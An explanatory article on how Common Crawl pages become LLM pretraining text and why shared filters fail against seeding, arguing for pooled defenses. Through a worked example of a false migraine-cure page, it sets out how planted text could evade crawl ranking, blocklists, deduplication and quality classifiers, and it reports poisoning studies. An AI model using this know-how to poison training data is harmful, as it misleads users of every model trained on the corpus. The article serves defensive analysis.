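# Common Crawl as a shared source of training text, and the case for pooled defenses against seeding

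## What is Common Crawl, and how does a web page become training text?

Common Crawl is a free archive of web pages. A small US nonprofit of the same name publishes a new instalment roughly every month, which anyone can download. For most of the archive's history, its users were mainly researchers. In recent years they have mainly been the companies and research groups that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, a model learns by predicting text across a very large body of writing, called the pretraining corpus. Before using Common Crawl for this, developers filter it into a smaller dataset, called a derived corpus, or take one that somebody else has filtered. Because many models are trained on text from the same archive, text that enters it can reach every developer who uses it.

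Seeding is deliberately placing text on the web so that future models learn something from it, and a seeder is the person or organization that does it. A seeder may want models to repeat a false claim or recommend a brand. Another may want to change how models represent AI systems, say by publishing hundreds of stories in which AI assistants deceive their owners. Commercial seeding overlaps with ordinary marketing, and accurate and false product pages reach training data in the same way. In 2025, Common Crawl published a post on its blog telling businesses that their content must be in AI training data for customers to find them. Common Crawl has also described how marketers use its link rankings to judge how visible a site is to AI systems.

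### A sample of the web

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007. He had co-founded Applied Semantics, an advertising-software company that Google bought in 2003, and he left Google worried that its store of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), which draws on mid-2023 interviews with Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer, reports that this worry led him to start the project, which was meant to give small firms and lone researchers the kind of web data that only search companies had. Elbaz's family trust paid for almost all of it for over fifteen years, though Common Crawl's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) acknowledges more recent donations from some AI companies. Common Crawl had one employee around 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, a predecessor of the first ChatGPT model.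 It has since hired more people, and according to Common Crawl, Rich Skrenta, who created the search engine blekko, became executive director in 2023.

The October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages, or about 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The August crawl was nearly the same size. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that it covered 33.1 million registered domains and included 0.7 billion addresses new to the crawler, so about two thirds of the pages were return visits. No crawl in 2026 has come close to the 3–5 billion new pages a month still listed on the project's home page, *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data*.

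The archive covers a very small share of the internet, according to the crawl engineer, who told Baack that it is "absolutely not true" that the archive is a copy of the internet, as people often call it. Common Crawl puts its frontier, the addresses it could in principle visit, at over a trillion pages, and 2.16 billion is about 0.2 percent of that. The crawl also generally captures only part of each website, which Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe as a randomly selected subset of the site's pages. Some large sites are nearly absent because their owners block the crawler, as Facebook has for many years and the *New York Times* has more recently. The organization does not want to be much bigger. The director's view in 2023 was that a crawl ten times the size would reach lower-ranked pages and bring back more junk for users to filter out.

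### Discovery and the CrawlDB

Suppose a supplement seller sets up a small website with a page claiming that his capsules cure migraine. Before the page can become training text, Common Crawl's software has to find its address. According to *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project* (Nagel, 2022), a mailing-list reply by one of the project's engineers, new addresses come from the preceding monthly crawl, a small side crawl that runs just before the main one, and sitemaps, the lists of pages that many sites publish for search engines. The software picks among the candidates partly by rank and partly at random, and it caps the number it accepts from any one host or domain. Because of the cap, a seller who generates a million near-identical pages on one site would get far fewer than a million of them crawled.

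Accepted addresses go into a database called CrawlDB, which held 25 billion addresses in August 2023. It records each address's score and when the crawler last tried that address. An address drops out if the software has not come across it for 13 months. Common Crawl does not publish this database, so outsiders can see which pages a crawl captured but cannot directly see which ones were waiting to be crawled.

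### Ranking by harmonic centrality

CrawlDB holds many more addresses than one crawl can visit, so Common Crawl has to choose among them. For some years it used lists of good addresses donated by other companies, such as blekko. The donations dwindled, and since 2017 it has relied almost entirely on a formula called harmonic centrality.

Harmonic centrality measures how close a domain lies to all other domains if one travels only along links. Boldi and Vigna, in *Axioms for Centrality*, define it as

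H(x) = the sum, over every other domain y, of 1/d(y,x)

where d(y,x) is the number of link steps on the shortest path from y to x. (Their definition covers any network; Common Crawl applies it to domains.) A domain from which no path leads to x counts as infinitely distant and adds zero. Take a domain that three others link to directly and that four more can reach in two steps. The three add 1 each and the four add ½ each, so the score is 3 + 2 = 5. Only incoming paths count, and a site cannot raise its own score by linking out to famous ones.

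Common Crawl computes the scores from a map of links that it rebuilds from its three latest crawls. Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026) reports 118.0 million domains on that map and 2.8 billion links between them. The links include those that pages use to load images, fonts and scripts, so a domain can score well without many human readers.

Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to Google's PageRank because of spam. Under PageRank, a link counts for more when it comes from an important page, and a ring of fake sites can inflate one another's importance. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* calls harmonic centrality "harder to 'game'". On the July 2026 map, 30.0 million domains form a single cluster in which every domain can reach every other by following links. Suppose, for illustration, that all of them were four steps from some well-known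 site. They would give it a score of about 7.5 million. If the supplement seller registered a thousand domains and linked them all to his own site, they would add 1,000 to its score. Even that would happen only after the crawler had visited those domains, because the map contains only links found on crawled pages.

One real link from the well-known site would help him much more. Every domain that reaches that site in four steps would reach his in five, so his score would be about 6 million, four fifths of the well-known site's. The formula therefore protects well against link farms but rather little against a single well-placed link. The link's effect on crawling is harder to estimate, because the crawler uses a domain's rank, and among 118 million domains a score one fifth lower could mean a rank a great many places lower.

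Nagel (2023) explains in *Mixture of questions*, another mailing-list reply, that a domain's rank sets how many addresses the crawler samples from it. A high-ranking domain is more likely to be in a crawl and has more of its pages there. The software computes one score per domain and applies it to all the domain's pages. The seller may therefore do better to post his claim on a forum or wiki whose domain already ranks high than on his own site.

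Common Crawl then moves new addresses up the list, along with addresses it has not fetched for a while. The monthly quota, rather than a fixed score, determines the cutoff. A page that never changes gets fewer and fewer visits, according to a Common Crawl (2026) post on measuring how much of a site it has covered. A planted page that its owner leaves unchanged might therefore appear in one crawl and be missing from the next several.

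Domains differ in the same way. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), by three Common Crawl engineers, models each crawl as a draw from an urn of domains, some of which disappear between draws. It estimates the survival rate and the coverage of each draw by two independent methods. The two methods gave different estimates for the crawls of 2020 to 2025 when the model treated all domains as one uniform kind. The estimates converged once the model divided the domains into a persistent core and a changeable shell, though the model still fit the shell imperfectly. A text on a core domain gets repeated chances of capture, but the seller's new site would start out in the shell.

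### Fetching and the archive file

The crawler, CCBot, requests each page on the month's list. It obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not visit, and it does not log in to sites or bypass paywalls. It collects almost entirely HTML, the code of the page, and rarely images or PDFs. Since March 2025 it has truncated files at 5 mebibytes, up from 1.

Common Crawl publishes the results in parallel sets of files. The WARC files hold each page as the server delivered it, and the WET files hold the plain text that Common Crawl extracted from the HTML. For August 2026, the compressed WARC files came to 84.78 tebibytes and the compressed WET files to 5.84, which gives an idea of how little of a web page is writing. Each crawl is a separate dataset, and a developer chooses which crawls to download and combine, so the seller's page needs to be in only one of the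 chosen crawls.

### From archive to pretraining corpus

From here on the developers do the work, each in its own way and not always in the same order.

Text extraction turns HTML into plain text for training. It should remove menus, error messages and cookie notices but keep the article. A developer can use the WET files as they are or run its own extraction program on the WARC files. This choice can determine whether the training text includes, for instance, reader comments under an article.

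Many pipelines then filter by language, and the most popular derived corpora keep only English. Common Crawl (2024) estimated in a submission to a British government consultation on copyright that English made up around 43 percent of the crawled content in late 2024, so an English-only filter would remove more than half of the archive.

Rule-based filters then check simple features of the text. One common rule keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Others drop a page if its address or text contains a word on a blocklist. Google used a crowdsourced list of obscene words to remove pornography from C4, its corpus derived from Common Crawl, but the filter also removed harmless pages by and for LGBTQ people.

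A quality classifier is a small model that scores each document by how closely it resembles a reference collection that the developer considers good. For Pile-CC, a derived corpus from the research group EleutherAI, the reference was the text of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and given at least three upvotes. EleutherAI set the passing score to get the corpus size it needed. Baack cites an objection from earlier research that a classifier applied too aggressively selects documents with the superficial features of good writing, whether or not the writing is good. A seeder can write documents with those features to help them pass the classifier.

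Deduplication removes pages, or passages within pages, that are identical or nearly identical. It works against the crudest form of seeding, in which the same paragraph appears on a thousand sites. An attacker's obvious response is to reword each copy, which language models have made easy.

Last, the developer sets the training mix, which is how much of the model's training text comes from each source. Since 2020 most developers have combined web text with smaller chosen collections such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and out-of-copyright books. Baack reports that more than 80 percent of GPT-3's tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text) came from Common Crawl, whereas the *New York Times*, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, put Common Crawl at 60 percent of the training mix. The figures can both be right, because the higher one fits a count of the text available and the lower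 one fits a mix that used the small collections more heavily than their size alone would imply.

The migraine page's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in a finished corpus. Each stage lowers that chance. If Common Crawl captured one such page in ten, and a developer's filters kept a quarter of those, the probability would be 2.5 percent for that crawl and that developer (the numbers are made up). The usual filters check language, wording, resemblance and repetition, not whether the capsules cure migraine, so a fluent page that makes a false claim once can pass all of them.

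### Why Common Crawl does not remove content

Common Crawl could in theory remove text it believed someone had planted, and every later user would benefit, but it declines on principle to police content. Its director told Baack that "ripping pages out of the internet" is the wrong way to change what a language model does, and that the change has to happen "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

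He argued that a page one user wants removed may be one that another user needs. For example, a researcher measuring how common hate speech is in a country needs the archive to include it. He also objected to a rule that would let people read a page but bar machines from reading it. He wanted to protect "the integrity of the corpus", so that researchers could get a copy of anything on the web. Baack is not persuaded by these arguments when the data is used for language models. He says Common Crawl wants problematic material in the archive but does not want to label it, which leaves all of that work to developers whose filtering is often crude.

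Common Crawl does intervene against one kind of spam, the domain park, which is a large net of interlinked junk pages. A crawler that enters one can keep following links until most of the month's crawl consists of, in the director's words, "junk pages trying to sell you blenders and stuff". Software does not detect these nets reliably, so staff watch the crawl and step in by hand. Their aim is to keep the crawler moving and the sample diverse, so they would have no reason to act against a seeder who put forty tidy pages on forty ordinary sites.

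Baack's evidence on this point dates from 2023 and consists of two interviews of about 40 minutes each and the project's public documents. Common Crawl has since put the same position in writing. In its British submission of December 2024, it argued that the point of ingestion "must be protected", that responsibility lies with whoever uses the data, and that removing data from the archive is not the most effective way to ensure responsible behavior. Its blog announcements up to October 2026 include quality labels that users may apply or ignore, but no end to the policy.

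Common Crawl has changed how it handles copyright complaints. In 2025 it began to publish a registry of the legal opt-out requests it receives. A single entry from a trade association covers more than 900 news sites. Publishers doubt that the requests have much effect. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports a cease-and-desist letter from a second trade body, Digital Content Next. Tobitt also notes that *The Atlantic* found *New York Times* articles still available in the archive after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them. Common Crawl denies misleading anyone. It says it cannot edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its search tools.

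Opt-outs of this sort do little about seeding, because the owner of a planted page wants it included. The permanence of the files matters more. If the supplement seller took his site down tomorrow, any crawl that had already captured the migraine page would still contain it, and a developer who downloaded that crawl years later would get the page too.

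## How many developers' corpora come from Common Crawl?

Suppose two developers both train on the supplement seller's migraine page. There are four things they might have in common, which are easy to confuse:

- Both may use the same archive. They download Common Crawl's files and process them separately, so CCBot needs to capture the page only once, but the page must pass two sets of filters.
- Both may use the same derived corpus, such as C4 or FineWeb. A third party has already done the filtering, and a page that passed it once is in both developers' data.
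- Both may use the same filters, perhaps on text from different sources. Wording that passes the filters at one developer will probably pass them at the other.
- They may share only the public web. Each sends out its own crawler, and both crawlers find the page because the seller's site is open to everyone.

Most published figures are about the archive.

### The Mozilla count

The best-known figure comes from *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack 2024), a report for the Mozilla Foundation. Baack took 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 from two academic surveys and read each model's paper to see whether its developers had used Common Crawl. At least 30 of the 47 (64 percent) had.

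That figure is a minimum, because Baack classed models as unknown if their developers had disclosed nothing about the training data, and these included prominent models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. The figure is also three years old, and it counts models, not developers, so a developer with five models is counted five times. A model trained on a little Common Crawl text counts as much as one trained on nothing else.

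According to the same review, most developers used a filtered version of the archive that someone else had published, and C4 and Pile-CC were among the most popular. Meta used two versions for its first Llama model. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that in early experiments, using a variety of pre-processed Common Crawl datasets improved performance. As a result, a page rejected by one version's filters could still enter the training data through the other.

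Precedent was another reason to use Common Crawl. BigScience, an international project that built an open language model in 2021 and 2022, added a filtered version partly because leaving it out would have made the model hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Why GPT-3 has two figures

The two shares quoted for GPT-3, over 80 percent and 60 percent, come from one table in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model. After filtering, OpenAI had 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl and 89 billion from four smaller collections, so Common Crawl made up 82 percent of the available text. Its share of the training mix was 60 percent because OpenAI sampled the collections it considered better more often.

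The number of times a model reads a source, on average, is

weight in the mix × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the source

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, 60 percent of them from Common Crawl. Those 180 billion tokens equal 44 percent of the 410 billion Common Crawl tokens that had passed OpenAI's filters. A seeded page that reached the filtered corpus in 2020 therefore had roughly a 44 percent chance of being used to train GPT-3. By comparison, the model trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over.

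### Open corpora since 2024

The same calculation is possible for newer models whose developers publish their data. Dolma 3 is the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that releases its training data along with its models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2 started with 104 Common Crawl crawls containing 252.6 billion documents. Rule-based filters and a language filter cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication left 9.7 billion.

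*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplied 97 percent of the documents available in Dolma 3. Measured in tokens, the share is 87 percent, because the academic papers in the pool average about 9,600 tokens each and the web pages about 840. In the mix that Ai2 actually trained on, it is 76 percent, because Ai2 repeated code and mathematics and left out much of the web text. The 76 percent figure is the best measure of how much of the model's training text came from Common Crawl, but it is slightly low because Ai2 separately lists FineMath, a set of mathematical web pages that Hugging Face extracted from Common Crawl.

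Ai2 did most of this filtering itself, so Dolma 3 is mainly evidence of a shared archive. But Ai2 also reused text already extracted from the archive for another corpus, DCLM, and followed DCLM's filtering closely. Its previous model, OLMo 2, depended on DCLM far more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 3.71 trillion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, the filtered version of DCLM, in a mix of about 3.9 trillion. Anything that got past DCLM's filters could end up in the training data of OLMo 2 and of every other model whose developers used the same files.

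DCLM and FineWeb both consist entirely of Common Crawl text, as Graf and colleagues note. A developer that gets all its web text from either one is therefore getting it all from Common Crawl, even if it has never dealt with Common Crawl directly.

Nvidia's corpus Nemotron-CC is also derived from Common Crawl. To compare it with other corpora, *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes training test models on fixed proportions of 73 percent English Common Crawl text and 27 percent code, papers, books, patents and Wikipedia, changing only the Common Crawl text. The 73 percent shows what Nvidia considered a reasonable proportion, but it is not a measurement of any model that Nvidia released.

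| Corpus or model | Common Crawl's share | What the share counts | What it shows developers sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 82% | tokens available | archive |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 60% | training mix | archive |
| DCLM, FineWeb | 100% | documents | archive, and a derived corpus for anyone who reuses them |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | about 95% | tokens in the mix, all through DCLM | derived corpus |
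| Dolma 3 (2025) | 97% | documents available | archive |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | 87% | tokens available | archive |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | 76% | tokens in the mix | archive |
| Nemotron-CC tests (2024) | 73% | tokens in a test mix | archive |

Developers outside the United States differ in how much of their training data they release. In its comparison of models, *Olmo 3* classes the Swiss model Apertus and the French model Gaperon as fully open, so outsiders can examine their data much as they can examine Dolma 3. It classes the Chinese models Qwen3, from Alibaba, and MiMo, from Xiaomi, as open-weight. Anyone can download these models, but their developers have not released the training corpora, so outsiders can't count how many of the documents came from Common Crawl.

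### Microsoft's two sources of web pages

Microsoft has been unusually specific for a commercial developer. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a reasoning model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. Most of the model's web pages came from Microsoft's own crawler, which fetched about 1.2 trillion. Microsoft also took roughly 300 billion pages from Common Crawl, close to the whole archive, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts at over 300 billion. Many of the pages it took were repeat captures, and about 100 billion remained after Microsoft kept only the latest copy from each address.

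After Microsoft put both sources through the same filters and removed duplicates, the private crawl held about 190 billion documents and Common Crawl's portion held 24.2 billion, or 11 percent of the total. For the general English part of the corpus, Microsoft then scored documents for quality, dropped the bottom 70 percent and applied further rules to the rest. It kept 4.6 billion documents from its own crawl and 2.8 billion from Common Crawl, so Common Crawl supplied 38 percent of that part.

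In this last round, at least 12 percent of the pages from Common Crawl survived, even with its non-English pages included in the total, compared with about 6 percent of the English pages from the private crawl. Microsoft does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that Common Crawl uses link rankings to choose what it visits, which steers it toward established sites.

The 38 percent is a lower bound on the overlap with Common Crawl. When two datasets contained the same document, Microsoft kept only the copy in the dataset it ranked higher. If it ranked its own crawl higher, some of the 4.6 billion documents are in Common Crawl too. But the figure covers only general English web pages, and the full corpus also includes code, PDFs, books and journals.

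Microsoft therefore uses the same archive as other developers, but not the corpora they derived from it. It used no open training datasets, and its web data excluded pages from huggingface.co, where developers publish such datasets. It does use at least one of the same filters as other developers, a public blocklist of adult and pirate sites.

Microsoft had advertised its MAI models as trained only on "enterprise grade, clean and commercially licensed data", a claim that The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* contrasts with the company's technical paper. This is a reason to give little weight to general descriptions of training data, including those from companies that publish no technical paper to check them against.

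### What other closed developers disclose

OpenAI (GPTBot), Anthropic (ClaudeBot), Google (Google-Extended) and Meta (Meta-ExternalAgent) tell site owners which crawler or setting to name in robots.txt to keep pages out of AI training. These companies can therefore collect web text without Common Crawl, but they may still use it, as Microsoft does alongside its own collection.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

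Large developers were slow to comply. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and that Mistral's description was no closer to the template. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had only five summaries to grade for *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, none of them from a leading developer. Apertus got the best marks of the four that passed, and Microsoft's summary for its small Phi model failed.

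More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. Maynard, who compiles them into a public dataset, counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, but found none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI that used the template. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin published a larger count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It found summaries from Anthropic and Mistral on pages it says it came across almost by accident. Maynard may have missed them, or the companies may have posted them later.

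A company that has filed a summary for one model has not necessarily filed one for the next. The tracker in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models for which the lab could not find summaries, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Even a complete summary gives little information about how much a developer depends on Common Crawl. According to Maynard, it gives a broad size band for each type of content, the date when data collection ended, and a yes or no for each category of source. A "yes" shows that the developer used a category, but not how much of the corpus came from it. There is also no central register, so anyone comparing developers has to find the summaries one by one.

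California has also had a disclosure law since January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" that covers, among other things, the sources or owners of their datasets, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*. The law does not define how much detail the summary needs, and developers regard the composition of their data as a trade secret. In August 2026 the European Commission sent leading developers its first demands for information under the AI Act, some of them about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The replies might reveal more about sources, but they go to the Commission rather than to the public.

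Outsiders do not know what share of the training text for the current OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models came from Common Crawl, which crawls the companies used, or whether any of them started from a corpus that someone else had filtered. Testing the finished models would not answer these questions, because a chatbot that repeats the migraine claim could have learned it from Common Crawl's copy of the page, from the company's own copy, or from a forum post that quoted it.

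Indirect evidence suggests that some developers still depend on Common Crawl. OpenAI, Google and Meta all used it when they still described their data openly, and Microsoft found it worth adding to a private crawl several times its size. It would be surprising if all the others had dropped a free source of that size. But this is a guess about what companies would sensibly do, and it gives no basis for estimating proportions.

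### Is the dependence weakening?

Some sites have withdrawn from the archive by blocking CCBot. In early 2024 Baack expected their number to grow as owners objected to AI training, and the publishers' complaints since then support that expectation. How much text developers have lost as a result is much less certain. A new block applies only to future crawls, while developers combine many old ones. OpenAI used 41 for GPT-3, and Ai2 used 104 for Dolma 3. Microsoft's rule of keeping the latest copy from each address would keep a newspaper article that CCBot captured before the newspaper blocked it.

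Seeders, of course, do not block the crawler, so as publishers leave, planted pages make up a slightly larger part of what remains.

Private crawls reduce dependence on Common Crawl more directly, since a developer with its own crawler can collect pages that Common Crawl never visited, but the developer still depends on the public web. Microsoft's crawler fetched about twelve times as many pages as the 100 billion distinct addresses Microsoft got from Common Crawl. A new and obscure site like the supplement seller's probably has a better chance of being in Microsoft's crawl, though English pages from that crawl passed Microsoft's last round of filters only about half as often as those from Common Crawl.

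Licensed text is different because an ordinary seeder cannot add a page to a publisher's back catalog. Microsoft acquired books and journals from publishers and other providers and bought other datasets, but it used them to supplement its web text.

Synthetic rewriting makes dependence on Common Crawl harder to see. For Nemotron-CC, Nvidia had language models turn web pages into other forms, such as encyclopedia-style passages, question-and-answer pairs and lists of facts. A developer might reasonably label the result "synthetic" in a table of sources, although its content came from Common Crawl. Rewriting also does not reliably remove planted claims. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, about two thirds of the claims they had written to change a model's beliefs kept their meaning. Microsoft chose not to use synthetic text in pretraining.

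Some researchers select text for their corpora by copyright status. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes two such corpora, the Common Pile, which is the data behind the Comma models, and Common Corpus, which is said to be free of copyrighted works. Both rely much less on unselected web text, though the Common Pile includes openly licensed pages from Common Crawl. The overview still calls Common Crawl foundational for training most language models.

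## Which filters and blocklists do developers share, and what do they miss?

Developers who filter Common Crawl themselves usually reuse some existing filters. Many take a list of bad domains from a French university, rules that Google and DeepMind published with earlier models, and a scoring program that another group trained. *ReScraper* (2026) describes the common process as filtering on language, length, symbols and repetition, followed by deduplication, and lists C4 and Dolma among the corpora that follow it. Two developers can therefore accept and reject mostly the same pages without exchanging data.

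### Lists of domains and words

UT1, a widely shared set of domain lists from the University of Toulouse, is sorted by theme, and schools use it to control what pupils can open. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes the OSCAR 22.01 corpus, both people and automated searches add entries, and one man, Fabrice Prigent, updates the lists two or three times a week. Developers work from the copy they downloaded, so later corrections do not reach a finished corpus.

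*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes using ten UT1 categories to filter RefinedWeb, the derived corpus behind the Falcon models. The ten categories contained about 4.6 million domains, 99 percent of them adult sites. Most of the others (42,445) were phishing and malware sites. There were also 1,365 online casinos and 390 sites in a category for hate and racism. None of the ten categories covers false health claims or hidden advertising. The list matched 0.73 percent of the 832 million pages the team checked.

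Fewer than 100 of the matching domains were on the list by mistake, but they included popular blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites with thousands of pages each, so they accounted for a significant part of what the list removed. The team found them by inspecting every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages. A developer who skips that check could remove a whole blogging platform, along with any planted posts on it.

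Other developers have adapted UT1 or replaced it. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) used UT1 labels that came with RedPajama, an earlier corpus derived from Common Crawl. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) added tests, such as how many of a site's pages name a dating service, to cover Japanese sites better, and acknowledges that the result blocks many harmless sites. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes lists of about 13 million domains and 36,289 words that its developers made themselves.

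For C4, Google removed every page that contained even one entry from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". Penedo and colleagues objected that such rules easily block medical and legal pages, so they checked only page addresses for bad words, which they sorted by severity. The worst words ban an address even when they appear inside a longer string, others only when they appear as whole words, and mild ones such as "webcam" only when at least two appear.

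Lists of this kind remove very little text. *FLUX* (2026) applied UT1 and a similar three-level word filter to part of a 2025 crawl. UT1 removed 0.26 percent of the tokens, and the word filter's three levels together removed 0.08 percent.

### Rules about form

Many papers use the same two sets of filtering rules. One comes from C4 and works mostly on lines, for example by keeping only those that end in a punctuation mark. The other comes from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021, and works on whole documents. It removes pages that are unusually short or long, or that contain too many symbols, too much repeated text, or too many "words" with no letters. Developers use both sets to remove menus, keyword lists and other machine-made clutter.

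Ai2 combined the Gopher and C4 rules for the first version of its Dolma corpus. *Dolma* (2024) reports that, in tests on small models, C4's punctuation rule alone gave better results than either full set. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish corpus that was also filtered with both sets. RefinedWeb's developers used Gopher's rules and added some that discard single lines, such as those that are mostly capitals or are counters like "3 likes". If the flagged lines contain more than 5 percent of a page's words, the whole page is discarded.

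### Quality classifiers

RefinedWeb and the first Dolma both avoided quality classifiers, and the RefinedWeb paper cites the risk of adding bias. Ai2, which built Dolma, has since started using them, and several developers have adopted the classifier from DCLM.

DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a free program that learns which words are typical of each of two sets of examples. It can then score a new document with very little computation. *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper on DCLM, describes training it on single words and pairs of neighboring words. The negative examples were ordinary web pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that some of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and responses for training AI assistants. The rest were questions and their top-scoring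 answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A high score therefore means that a page's wording resembles a helpful answer.

Ai2 used the published DCLM classifier to choose web text for a later stage of training OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that a cutoff score of 0.03311014 kept about 66 percent of the web text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes another corpus that uses the same classifier and one of its own.

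Ai2 trained and published a new classifier for Dolma 3, taking its positive examples from both of DCLM's sources and from two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. The new classifier probably gives high scores to much the same writing as the old one, so the two shouldn't be counted as independent checks. The classifier for FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, instead scores a page's educational value from 0 to 5.

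| Shared filter | Built to catch | Size or upkeep | Used for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UT1 domain lists | pornography, phishing, malware, gambling | about 4.6 million domains in RefinedWeb's copy (2023); updates two or three times a week (as of 2022) | RefinedWeb, OSCAR 22.01, Lucie, the Japanese corpus, FLUX |
| "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene" word list | pornography | crowdsourced | C4 |
| Words in addresses, at three levels | pornography | RefinedWeb's team chose the words by hand | RefinedWeb; FLUX has a similar filter |
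| C4 rules | menus, boilerplate | published with C4 | C4, first Dolma, Lucie, the Turkish corpus |
| Gopher rules | keyword lists, symbols, repetition | published in 2021 | RefinedWeb, FineWeb, first Dolma, Lucie, the Turkish corpus |
| DCLM classifier | text unlike instructions and explanations | published in 2024 | DCLM, OLMo 2, GneissWeb |
| Dolma 3 classifier | text unlike instructions, explanations and chats | published in 2025 | Dolma 3 |
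| FineWeb-Edu classifier | text of little educational value | scores from 0 to 5 | FineWeb-Edu |

Some developers are moving away from the public classifiers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers with two that Beam's developers trained, and both private classifiers did better on all three tests. On general web text, the better one made training 1.35 times as efficient as DCLM's did. If other large developers get similar results, their classifiers will diverge, though for reasons unrelated to seeding.

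### Why the migraine page passes

The supplement seller's migraine page has few of the features these filters check for. His domain is new and has nothing to do with pornography or malware, so UT1 is unlikely to list it. The address contains no banned word, and the text consists of normal paragraphs that end in periods.

A classifier might even favor the page. If the seller writes it as an answer to "Why do my migraines keep coming back?", it will resemble the Reddit answers among DCLM's positive examples. If he has a chatbot write it, it may resemble OpenHermes too, since that collection is synthetic.

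Filters are more likely to remove open advertising. The developers of the Turkish corpus told a language model to grade advertising and text written for search engines below 3, and gambling at 0, then trained a fastText classifier on the grades. A page full of prices and "buy now" buttons would probably score low. The seller could instead write a calm explanation of migraine that recommends his capsules in the sixth paragraph.

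In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested public filters on deliberately incorrect text. Some of it came from Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI use to feed crawlers fluent text and code with deliberate errors. Three annotators checked a sample and found errors in about 70 percent of the text documents. DCLM's classifier still gave a passing score to 42.6 percent of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the raw crawl. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also scored Poison Fountain's text slightly higher, on average, than text from FineWeb.

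Other filters did remove much of this text, but for reasons unrelated to the errors. Most removals came from the Gopher rule that most words must contain a letter. Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and the same rule removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate. It would not remove a migraine page written in plain prose.

Layout also affects whether a page passes the filters. The researchers generated nonsense text and put it in the format of a real crawler trap, a site that feeds crawlers endless junk pages. FineWeb's filters passed 91.9 percent of the pages when each paragraph ended with a period, but only 16.4 percent when the periods were removed. DCLM's pipeline rejected nearly all of the pages in both cases, so a learned classifier can be useful against incoherent text, though it is weak against text that is coherent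 and false.

Zhang and colleagues also ran examples from three published poisoning attacks through the filters, alongside their clean originals. The poisoned and clean versions survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. The researchers did not test persuasive writing about health or brands, and they had no access to companies' private filters. Still, none of the public filters they tested checks a claim against a reliable source, so there is little reason to expect those filters to remove the migraine page more often than an honest page in the same style.

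Existing pipelines also score each document in isolation and ignore the links between sites, as *Pretraining Data Selection via Web Graph Centrality* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) points out. Forty reworded migraine pages on forty sites would therefore get forty separate scores. Deduplication compares documents, but only for shared wording.

Badoni and colleagues tried using the links to choose training text. Taking half the documents from well-connected sites and half from sites at the edge of the web raised a small model's average score on 23 tasks from 39.8 to 41.4 percent. Developers who adopted this method for its performance would still take half their text from the edge of the web, where new, obscure sites like the seller's tend to be.

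### What publication gives seeders and auditors

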